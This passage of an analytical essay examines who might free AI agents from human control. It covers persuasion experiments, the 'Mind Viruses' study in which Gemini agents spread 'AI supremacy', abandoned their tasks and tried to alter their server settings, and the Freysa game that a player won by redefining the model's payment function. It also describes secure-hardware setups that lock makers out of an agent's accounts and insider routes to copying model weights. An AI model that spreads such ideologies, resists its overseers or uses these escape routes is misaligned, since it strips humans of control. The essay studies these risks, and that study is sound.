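Experiments give better evidence about how well AI can persuade people, though not about persuading people to free it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

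The AIs moved people about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Random online workers moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. After roughly eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When it had to send short messages at human typing speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

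In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21p. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's 13-point shift in opinion had shrunk to about 2 points, and they could no longer detect the effect on donations.

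This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people, but only weak evidence that a chatbot could persuade someone to free it. The researchers told the AIs what to argue for, and the request was small and respectable. James spent hundreds of times as much, on something he had to hide from his wife. The methods also differed, since the AIs in the experiments persuaded people with large numbers of facts, while Eu offered affection and a shared secret.

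The experiments might understate the danger for two reasons. First, they measured the effect of a single short conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it. James, by contrast, talked to ChatGPT for weeks. Second, the results are averages, so they reveal little about the rare person whom a chatbot could fully persuade, and a release would need only one such person.

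### Ideologies that pass between agents

AI agents can also persuade one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ideology could spread through a group of them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the main setup, six agents worked on a shared software project. The researchers wrote an ideology and an urge to spread it into one agent's standing instructions, and allowed that agent only to message the others.

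They had developed these instructions by having another model rewrite them over many generations and keeping the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the ideology at the end.

"AI supremacy", the view that AIs should be liberated and dominate humans, spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B. It didn't spread among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. "AI welfare", the milder view that AIs may deserve moral consideration, also spread in models where AI supremacy hadn't. In one trial, a group of Gemini agents abandoned their work, wrote a manifesto, set up scripts to preserve it and tried to change the settings of the cloud server they were running on. Agents reached that last step in only one trial in 20.

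The ideologies were fragile when passed on repeatedly. In a second setup, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. After several meetings, one AI supremacy message had softened into a plan to wait until humans decided what the goals should be. Messages that demanded exact copying lasted longer, but a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, where their evolved messages failed to spread through posts alone. They found no sign of a very successful outbreak on the real site.

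An agent that picked up such an ideology and escaped would be out of control, but nobody would have freed it unless someone had planted the ideology for that purpose. A believer could try this by sending a liberation message to other people's agents, which would be a level 3 attempt and would not require a server or stolen weights. For now, developers can apparently prevent most of this with a paragraph of text.

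Papadopoulos and colleagues also noticed that their evolved messages kept drifting towards the same style, full of consciousness, echoes, mirrors and resonance, largely regardless of their subject. An agent spreading a love of whales wrote of insights "still trembling from the deep". The style closely resembles that of Lopez's spiral personas. This suggests that such language can appear simply because it spreads well, so a chatbot's use of it is little reason to think that a mind is trapped inside.

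### Illness or conviction?

One strong objection is that these cases are about illness, and so are no evidence of what a person of conviction would do. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told CNN in 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients to hospital with psychosis that talking to chatbots had partly made worse. OpenAI estimates that about 7 in every 10,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be manic or psychotic, though NPR couldn't verify the figure. It would be cruel and inaccurate to call people in that position a radical movement.

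But illness doesn't account for everyone. In KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, the journalist Miles Klee passes on a psychiatrist's advice to speak of delusions rather than psychosis, because delusions also affect people with no diagnosis of a psychotic illness. James took a low dose of an antidepressant but had no history of psychosis or delusions, and Brooks reported no earlier mental health problems. Lopez thought psychosis was the exception among users of spiral personas. These are mostly people's own reports and one writer's impressions, so nobody knows the true proportions.

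Someone with a delusion can also act on a reasonable moral principle. James seems to have reasoned that a sentient being was imprisoned, that he could get it out, and that he therefore should. Many thoughtful people would agree if they believed the first two claims. His mistakes were about facts, which is why he could give up the project in an afternoon because of a newspaper article.

That makes people like James bad at planning a release, since anyone who understood where the weights were would have known the plan couldn't work. It also means that correcting their mistakes can stop them. Lemoine is a better example of conviction, because he kept defending LaMDA after his employer and several AI experts had told him he was wrong. Correction would do even less to stop someone who knows exactly how a language model works, starts with an open-weight model and still thinks it might be a moral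 patient.

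## Have accelerationists given AI agents money or independence?

Some people who understand language models well have given money to AI agents, and a few have tried to give them some independence. The most famous is Marc Andreessen, who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and sent $50,000 to a bot in July 2024. Most of the others build cryptocurrency software, partly because banks won't open accounts for programs. But a program can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet if it holds the wallet's private key, a secret number that works like a password.

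### Andy Ayrey's bot

Andreessen's money went to Truth Terminal, a bot that began posting on X in June 2024. Helm's profile in The Information describes its maker, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey also created the Infinite Backrooms, the source of the prayer posted in the Way of the Future Reddit group. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, explains that Ayrey started with Llama 70b, an open-weight model, and trained it further on his own chats with a version of Claude Opus that he had persuaded to drop its usual restraint. The resulting bot was foul-mouthed and posted constantly about how ideas spread, especially about a joke religion based on Goatse, a notoriously obscene image from the early web.

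Truth Terminal couldn't post anything without Ayrey. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he told X users the tweets were the bot's own, but that he checked them for "isms and infohazards" before posting them. He also chose which posts it would reply to. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described picking one branch of the model's output and generating further text from there. If he chose among five continuations at each of four steps, he would be selecting one of 625 possible posts, all written by the model.

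Some of those posts were about the bot's own treatment. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024) quotes one that demanded protection from destruction and "tokenisation" and called its author "a being, of sorts". In early conversations, the model had also told Ayrey that it didn't want him to delete it and that it felt sad when he turned it off.

James, the man with the computer in his basement, might have taken these lines as a plea for rescue. Ayrey knew he had trained the model on his own chats, and he told CIP that people who talk to such systems often don't realise they are speaking to "a mirror of sorts". He did say the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf, but through its humour and "stickiness" rather than its suffering.

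### What Andreessen paid for

On 8 or 9 July 2024, Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal", according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* (2024). He was bantering with a bot, which replied that it would also buy him. Taken out of context, the post would be the plainest call to free an AI agent that any leading accelerationist has made.

The bot's side of the conversation was about ownership. It posted that it didn't want Andreessen to buy it and would prefer a "mandate" that people respect its intentions. It then proposed that he take on an obligation to release it, or something equally good, as open source. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. International Business Times lists the reply:

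- "a CPU to call my own"
- $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings"
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case it lost its ability to make money

DL News also lists a "token of appreciation" for the bot's creator among the terms, and says the bot wanted to be released so that it could make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate the "goatse singularity". Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin to the address the bot posted. Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived.

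Even if Andreessen had insisted on the release, it wouldn't have freed an agent, because whoever ran a copy would have controlled it.

That October, Andreessen said he had made a personal, unconditional research grant to the bot "and its creator". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) gives a more sceptical account, in which he knew he was paying Ayrey and both men played up the story for laughs. Protos cites no private admission, but the two accounts are closer than they look, because Andreessen named Ayrey as a recipient and the payment could have been both a joke and a research grant.

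Andreessen's gift had no conditions, which is the best evidence that he didn't mean it to free the bot. The bot had asked for a binding promise about its release, but Andreessen instead made a gift that left Ayrey free to do as he liked. Someone who thought a captive was asking for help would at least have wanted to know whether the money freed it. The amount is also weak evidence of conviction, because a billionaire giving $50,000 is like someone with $200,000 giving $10.

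His firm's later grant also looks like support for research. In June 2025, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, announced a grant to Ayrey for exploring AI autonomy through "semi-autonomous agents". Other recipients were building software tests and tools for running models. Publicity may have mattered as well, since Andreessen Horowitz invests in both AI and cryptocurrency, and a bot with a bitcoin wallet advertises both. To separate these motives, it would help to know whether Andreessen ever asked what became of the CPU, and whether he has given money to any agent without an audience.

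### The millionaire that couldn't spend

On 10 October 2024 somebody launched a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, as a tribute to the bot's religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and traders rushed to buy. People also sent coins to the bot's wallet, which soon held about 1.93 million GOAT. According to Lazar, the bot had its first million dollars on 20 October, when the price reached 52 cents.

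In a popular version of the story, Andreessen paid to help the bot escape, and it then made its own fortune. Neither he nor the bot nor Ayrey created GOAT, and Andreessen said he didn't own any. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, trace the coin to the grant, which they say sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. But the bot had already posted about a token while asking for the money, so the grant's main contribution was probably fame.

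Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter amistrongeryet, called this a story about crypto, not AI. He noted that a coin's market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and that anyone who tried to sell most of them would find few buyers at that price. He also quoted a source who said the bot hadn't planned anything or manipulated anyone, because people had coached it into saying silly things and strangers had done the rest. Newman seems mostly right, but he leaves out that strangers sent valuable assets to a character because they liked its posts, and that most of them probably didn't check who held the key.

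Ayrey said publicly that he held the bot's wallet. Lazar noted that trying to trick the bot into sending its money was therefore pointless, since only Ayrey could send it. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey's plan to move the wallet to a legal entity, such as a trust. A trust would have trustees, so people would still have the right to decide what happened to the coins. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another joke currency, Fartcoin, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. In March 2025, Pirate Wires' *The First AI Meme God* put the bot's following at about a quarter of a million. Throughout, Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down.

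Ayrey's motives are harder to sort out than Andreessen's. He called the project a study of the risks of contagious ideas in an age of unlimited machine-made text, according to Coinlive. Lazar placed it between performance art, "gonzo" alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it. In October 2024 Ayrey reported owning 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000, but he could have started as an artist and been surprised by the money. His records of the outputs he rejected would help show how much of the project was research, and a full list of his trades would show whether he steered the bot's posts to suit his holdings.

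### An account that its makers couldn't use

Truth Terminal's popularity annoyed some engineers, because nobody outside the project could tell how much of its behaviour was Ayrey's doing. On 29 October 2024, staff from Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, and Teleport, a project of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE, an agent that was supposed to remove such doubt. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* compares watching Truth Terminal to watching a tightrope walker in a safety harness.

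The name is a pun on "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off area of computer hardware. A program inside it can hold data that even the machine's owner can't read, and the owner can't alter the program while it runs. The hardware issues a signed certificate that identifies the program, so outsiders can check whether the program matches the published code.

The developers gave the program an email account and an X account. It changed both passwords, kept the new ones inside the hardware, and removed the phone numbers, linked apps and open sessions that could have let a person back in. It also generated the key to its own Ethereum wallet. After that it posted every 30 minutes, and nobody else could post in its name.

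But the developers could still silence it. They wrote that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine it ran on. The language model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that could have refused the program's requests or tampered with the replies. X could have suspended the account. The program would also reveal its passwords to the developers seven days after launch, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI.

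So for one week the makers gave up the power to speak for the agent but kept the power to stop it. TEE_HEE therefore remained at level 2 by the definition used here. The technique solves one problem for anyone who really wants to free an agent, because it lets people bind themselves not to take an account back, but someone can still unplug the machine the agent runs on.

The exclusive control was planned to last seven days, but the post gives no end date for the experiment as a whole. The makers were still updating the public code on 7 November, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tee-he-he/err_err_ttyl* (2024).

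The makers said they mainly wanted to set a standard of proof for claims of autonomy, and they called an agent without such a certificate a "sophisticated puppet". Towards the end of the post, though, they describe AIs as genuine subjects with their own values and a right to refuse requests, and urge readers to set their pet rocks free "as demanded by the AI themselves". If they meant this, they acted partly because they believed AIs are moral patients. They also called the agent a pet rock and "thinking sand", which suggests they were enjoying themselves.

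Quick profit is the least likely motive. The makers denied any link to a token in their post and kept to that, even though the opportunity was obvious. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* (2024) records that an outsider created a coin named after the agent 34 minutes after its public introduction. Publicity is harder to rule out, because the demonstration also advertised the makers' skill with secure hardware. Their actions on the eighth day would be better evidence, because engineers with a successful demonstration would just have logged in to the agent's account, while people who believed the agent owned it would have had to justify taking it back.

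Nous Research's website carries the slogan "the AI accelerator company", so this project has the clearest accelerationist branding. However, the post argues that people shouldn't have to take a developer's word for what an AI did, not that anyone should build AI faster.

### Freysa's prize money

Freysa came online a few weeks later, on 22 November 2024, as a game. Its makers put a language model in charge of a pot of money and instructed it never to pay out. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to $4,500. The 300th message cost about $100. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* says that 70% of the fees went into the prize.

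Players tried posing as security auditors and appealing to trust between humans and machines. The winner instead convinced Freysa that its function for approving payments was also for accepting money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called the function to accept the donation and sent him the whole pot, as The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* explains. Later rounds included a prize for the first person to get Freysa to say "I love you". The fourth round ended in April 2025.

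Freysa is a strange example of freedom for an AI agent, because its makers gave it money it wasn't allowed to spend and paid strangers to make it break its only important rule. In an interview with The Block, Freysa described blockchains as its only path to "sovereign currency", but a model asked to play an independent AI would naturally produce a line like that.

The technical setup resembled TEE_HEE's. onchainlu's *Freysa* describes secure hardware that held the private keys and signed transactions, and ordinary systems outside it that sent the signed transactions to the network. Whoever ran those systems could have blocked the payments. The makers also wrote the rules of each round, so they decided the agent's purpose.

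Freysa's makers presented the game as a public test of AI security, and the winning trick is a useful lesson for anyone who plans to let a language model handle payments. But the game was also a business. If the whole $47,000 prize came from fees, players paid about $67,000, and roughly $20,000 went elsewhere. Freysa also has its own cryptocurrency, FAI, and Coinranking's *What is Freysa (FAI)?* describes how the game turned into a company-like project selling tools for "sovereign" agents. We can't judge whether the makers care about the agent's independence without knowing who received the remaining fees, how much FAI the makers own, and whether they would keep Freysa running if FAI became worthless.

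### The Automaton

An agent that earned enough to cover its own costs would be closer to independence than any of these. On 17 February 2026, a developer known as Sigil Wen announced an AI that he said could do this, improve over time and copy itself, all without human involvement. He named it the Automaton and said it was the first of its kind and the start of "Web 4.0". CryptoRank identifies him as a Thiel Fellow, one of the young people the investor Peter Thiel's foundation pays to pursue projects outside university.

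The idea addresses a practical complaint that the owner pays for the computing each time OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, wakes an agent to look for work. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that the Automaton shifts this cost to the agent. The agent checks its wallet as well as its tasks, spends less when the balance is low, and stops running when the money runs out. An agent that costs $10 a day to run and starts with $50 has five days to find a paying customer.

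The agent buys its computing from Conway Cloud, a service built by Wen's company, Conway Research. It pays in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and no human has to register or show identification. This removes one obstacle to setting an agent free, because a host that doesn't check who its customers are has no reason to turn away an agent without an owner.

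But Wen's company still provides the host. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* describes an open-source body with a closed-source "vital system". Anyone can copy the agent's code, but a copy that relies on Conway Cloud stops if Conway refuses to serve it. The person who starts an agent also keeps a complete log of the changes it makes to itself, according to BestHub's *Automaton*. The log would help its reader decide when to intervene.

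BestHub also reports that over 18,000 agents were registered within days of the launch. That figure doesn't show how many found a customer or how long any of them lasted, and Christopher considered it unproven that Conway Cloud worked on any meaningful scale. It would be fairly easy to test whether an agent supports itself, because payments on a public blockchain leave a record. An agent that supported itself for six months would show steady payments from unrelated customers, rather than money mostly from the person who launched it.

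Wen justifies the project by predicting in his manifesto that AIs will soon outnumber human users of the internet by orders of magnitude, and he argues that they need an internet designed for them. He may well believe this, but he also sells what those AIs would buy, so he has a financial reason to pursue the project too. The two motives would conflict if an automaton wanted to move to a competitor's servers, where it would be at least as independent but Conway would lose a customer. If Wen made it easy to leave, that would be good evidence that he cares about independent agents for their own sake.

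### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, replied two days after the launch in a post that began "Bro, this is wrong" (reproduced in ForkLog, 2026). His main complaint was that the Automaton lengthens the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", or how far an AI can go before a person notices what it is doing and corrects it. That distance is much longer for an agent limited only by its bank balance than for an assistant that asks before sending each email.

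Buterin thought that the harm for now was mostly "slop", meaning worthless machine-made content, instead of work that solves people's problems. He argued that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, the same habit would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that was bad for humanity. He added that the point of Ethereum was "to set us free", and by "us" he meant people. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* also reports the criticism that an agent isn't sovereign if it depends on a few centralised companies for its intelligence.

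An agent that relies on a big AI company's model is less independent than Wen claims, but that reliance also makes it easier to stop. Wen could answer the charge of false sovereignty by moving his agents to open-weight models on scattered machines, but this would worsen the feedback problem that Buterin worries about. Buterin can consistently make both criticisms, since one is about what the Automaton is and the other is about what it leads to.

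The defence Christopher reports came from Nader Dabit, a well-known figure among cryptocurrency developers, not from Wen. Dabit replied that crypto has always advanced through experiments that looked weird before anybody understood why they mattered. This is a good reason to allow odd projects in general, but it doesn't address Buterin's point that some experiments can't be undone. Christopher took a position between the two. He wanted more such experiments in controlled settings, partly because making survival an agent's goal seemed unwise when models already make some effort to avoid being turned off.

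A defender could also say that earning money is a form of human feedback, because customers pay only for what they want. The argument holds for an agent that sells honest translations, but if an agent can earn more by cheating its customers, its balance rises even when they don't get what they paid for.

Buterin, who advocates d/acc, is himself a kind of accelerationist. The dispute over the Automaton was therefore between people who agree that technology should move fast but disagree about whether humans should stay close enough to correct it.

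### Sincerity in public and in private

These cases are a poor guide to what a committed liberator would do, because everyone in them announced what they were doing. Publicity helps an artist, an investor or a company, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to hide what it is from its host, so a person who sincerely wanted to free one would have good reason to stay quiet. The public projects can't rule out a secret attempt. They do show that accelerationists and people in related crypto circles have been willing to fund agents and give up some control over them, though somebody could always shut the agents down.

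| Case | Stated motive | Remaining human control | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, 2024 | Unconditional support for independent AI research | Ayrey chose its posts, held its wallet and could shut it down | 2 |
| Ayrey's running of Truth Terminal, from 2024 | Studying how ideas spread through AI | The same | 2 |
| TEE_HEE, 2024 | Proving that no human was posting for the agent | Makers could unplug it at any time and recover its accounts after seven days | 2 |
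| Freysa, from 2024 | A public test of AI security, later tools for "sovereign" agents | Makers set the rules, and operators of the outside systems could block payments | 2 |
| The Automaton, 2026 | Building an internet for self-supporting AIs | Conway could refuse to host agents that relied on its service | 2, or 3 for a user who tried to give up every means of stopping one |

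## How many people hold these convictions, and do any work where powerful models are kept?

Someone planning to secretly release an AI won't announce it, so researchers can only estimate how many people hold beliefs that might lead to a release. Even that is difficult, because a person can think an AI deserves rights without wanting it to replace us, or accept being replaced without doing anything to bring it about. Pollsters have often asked about AI rights, but rarely about whether replacement would be acceptable, and apparently never about whether respondents would help it happen.

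### AI may deserve rights

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked US adults about AI minds since 2021 in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs (ones that can have experiences, such as pain) deserve to be treated with respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them.

Much of that agreement probably comes from the word "sentient". People can agree that a sentient machine would deserve respect even if they think no machine will ever feel anything. The institute also counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out everyone who answered "no opinion". If 304 people out of 1,000 agree and 200 have no opinion, the institute reports 38% agreement, not 30%.

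Anyone who thinks an AI needs rescuing today has to believe that sentient AIs already exist. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults believed this in November and December 2024, while 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. The researchers also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and only 11% said yes. Applied to all American adults, those percentages give roughly 45 million or 29 million believers, depending on how the researchers recruited participants.

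Even the lower figure may be too high, because people answer surveys carelessly. In the representative sample, 15% said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, which is hard to believe when only 29% said they had ever had a conversation with an AI.

The same survey gives a good reason not to treat believers in AI rights as potential liberators. In the representative sample, 66% wanted a ban on developing sentient AI, as did 57% of the Prolific sample. People can care about AIs and still want this ban, just as someone who thinks battery hens suffer can want farmers to stop breeding them.

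More people may come to believe in AI minds. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one was created. The median answer from the 51 who replied was 60%. Some pointed out that digital minds, unlike animals, could argue for their own moral status in human language. But this forecast comes from a small group and doesn't cover what the believers would do.

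### AI should be developed without restraint

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows how much a question's wording can matter. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description of it that mentioned "extreme risks" as well as enormous benefits. The results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI.

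| Position on AI development | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible" | All adults | 5% |
| Develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | All adults | 16% |
| Support "unrestricted development" | People who work in technology | 39% |
| Support "unrestricted development" | People who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can do | 39% |
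| Support "unrestricted development" | People who work in AI or machine learning | 52% |

For the last row, respondents rated "unrestricted development" separately from other approaches, so they could support several at once. The AI workers gave even more support to "heavily regulated development". At least 52% of them supported each approach, so at least 4% must have supported both, and the overlap was probably much larger. The row therefore doesn't prove that most people who build AI are accelerationists, though that reading would fit the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that such sentiment is "alarmingly common" among leading researchers. To get the 5% figure, the pollsters made people choose between going as fast as possible and more cautious options.

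A national sample of 2,000 also includes few people who work in AI, and fewer still at a leading company. The people who knew least about AI were as keen on unrestricted development as people in the technology industry, and probably not all of them got that view from accelerationist arguments about thermodynamics.

Vaguer statements get much more agreement. In a July poll by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 65.9% of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". A transhumanist and someone hoping for a better cancer drug would both agree with that.

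### AI may replace us

Pollsters have not directly asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and their closest question is about extinction. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason.

The nearly one-quarter of Americans who answered "bad" for extinction more likely misread the double negative, or disliked every argument against AI, than felt indifferent to humanity dying out. Between 22% and 24% also answered "bad" for each of the other five risks listed, including the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. A successionist might not mind extinction but would have no special reason to dismiss that risk.

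Other polls measure worry. YouGov found that 41% of Americans, and 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among those who aren't concerned, the poll doesn't separate people who think extinction is very unlikely from people who think it's likely and don't mind.

Surveys of AI researchers have the same limitation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question was how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

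A second group got a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. It should not have been higher than the first group's, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The second version includes a specific mechanism, which probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Who is asked affects the answer even more than the wording. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the mean was 50.5%, at least partly because people worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it.

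None of these questions reveals whether researchers would accept the outcome. A researcher who gives a 50% chance of extinction may be horrified by it, and one who gives 1% may be a disappointed successionist. No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether extinction or replacement could be acceptable, so the numbers in circulation are informal guesses:

- The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said that the number of people who think humanity should get out of AI's way is "small", but that they hold positions of great influence, according to the essay excerpted on Slashdot. He was giving an impression from dinners and parties.
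- The AI researcher Andrew Critch has written, from memory, that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction argued that it would be morally okay, and about another 5% that it would be good. People who will discuss extinction with a safety researcher aren't a random sample.
- TechIssuesToday mentions a "supposed 10%" of AI researchers who might accept human extinction if AI is superior. It takes the figure from a Reddit discussion, which may have been repeating Critch's.

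These guesses are compatible with successionism being rare but not negligible in the field. An anonymous survey could easily improve on them by asking a random sample of researchers whether they would accept a future with conscious AIs and no humans.

### I would help it do so

No pollster seems to have asked people whether they would help AI to replace humanity, or whether they would free an AI agent. An ordinary poll wouldn't reveal much anyway. Suppose one American adult in 100,000 would really free an agent, which is about 2,700 people. A poll of 2,000 adults would almost certainly include none of them, but if 1% of respondents ticked "yes" as a joke or by accident, it would still record 20 false "yes" answers.

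Online opt-in surveys are known to overstate how many people hold rare views. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12% of adults under 30 in one such survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. A similar survey finding that 12% of young adults would free an AI would be about as unreliable.

### Half a million users in crisis

The Honest Broker's *The Ten Commandments of the New AI Religion* says that "more than a half million" ChatGPT users show signs of mental illness in any given week. People sometimes treat this figure as a count of AI worshippers. The piece presents it alongside people who think they have found god in a chatbot. It also says that millions already accept parts of the new creed, but gives no source for that claim.

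The half million comes from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

OpenAI's figure isn't a count of believers, because most delusions have nothing to do with AI. Someone in a manic episode might tell ChatGPT about a plan to open nine restaurants, and someone with psychosis might describe neighbours listening through the walls. Many of these people would have been ill without the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 345 has schizophrenia. That is four times OpenAI's figure, even without counting mania or other causes of psychosis.

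Identifying the users is also hard. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 (0.05%), most of the half million would be false positives. The estimate would also miss calm believers. Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who introduced LaMDA to a lawyer, showed no obvious sign of either condition.

OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such attachment is closer to what led James to try to move the chatbot into his basement, but someone very attached to a chatbot may only want OpenAI to keep it running.

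### Successionists at AI companies

A few believers inside AI companies could matter more than millions outside, because they may have access to models that nobody else can copy. There is good evidence that some successionists have worked at such companies, but it consists of individual cases.

Vox reported that attendees at the worthy successor symposium in September 2025 included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Attending didn't imply agreement, since Brad Carson argued against nearly everyone there. The strongest evidence from the evening is a comment by one unnamed researcher from a major AI company, who said he was fine with humans not surviving. No published information shows whether he could copy his employer's models.

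David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" names more famous people but has less about their access to models. Price calls their position niche but says it has influential believers. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, points out that Richard Sutton, the most distinguished of them, doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. Larry Page has more power, because he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still control most of the votes at Google's parent company. Since Page can influence what Google builds, he has little need to smuggle anything out of it.

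The clearest case is Michael Druggan, who left xAI in July 2025. TechIssuesToday quotes him as saying he left because of posts on X about his "stance on AI philosophy". When another user wrote that they would prefer their child to live, he had replied "Selfish tbh". In a longer post, he imagined a future AI that mattered morally 10^100 times as much as a person. He argued that it would be "extremely selfish" of him to try to stop such an AI from coming into existence, even if the AI endangered the people he cared about most.

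Druggan's conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of his number. Even if the chance of an AI being that valuable were only one in 10^80, its expected value would equal that of 10^20 humans, more than ten billion times the number alive. Anyone can justify almost anything this way by imagining a large enough benefit, and he gave no reason to think such a being is possible.

He later said that he wasn't anti-human and didn't want extinction, but thought creating superintelligence was worth the risk. His argument was for not standing in an AI's way, which is less than helping one escape. There is no sign that he took model weights or tried to free an AI, so his posts are level 0 on the scale.

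His departure shows that at least one frontier company has employed an open successionist, and that it didn't want to keep him once his views caused controversy. His leaving may have made xAI a little safer. But other employees who agree with him now have a good reason to keep quiet, which makes them harder to notice and count.

### Who could copy the weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some rely on software and others on people, for example by bribing an employee or getting a spy hired. The report sorts attackers into five levels by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states, and places insiders on the third level with cybercrime syndicates.

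These levels describe what attackers can do and leave out their motives. A company has to protect its weights from a bribed employee and a true believer in many of the same ways, but the two might behave differently. Someone selling weights wants to keep them scarce, because a buyer won't pay much for a file that anybody can download, while a believer may want as many copies as possible. A believer also has no buyer who could be an informer and no unexplained income for investigators to find.

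Some insiders have leaked much more dangerous secrets out of conviction. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was 19. He later said he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb would lead to. An accelerationist who fears an AI monopoly could reason similarly, although Hall gave his secrets to a government rather than to everyone.

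AI companies know about the risk from insiders. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it explicitly excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the new standard was meant to stop. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy, but the exclusion illustrates how hard it is to keep model weights from someone who needs them for their job.

Companies don't publish how many employees can copy their best weights. Suppose the number at one company is 200, and one person in 100 sincerely thinks it would be good for AI to replace humans. If the views of the 200 are independent, the chance that at least one of them holds this belief is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Across several such companies, it would be close to certain. So someone with access probably holds this belief even if it is rare, but the calculation doesn't show whether that person would steal a model, let alone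 set up an agent with it.

### The LLaMA leak

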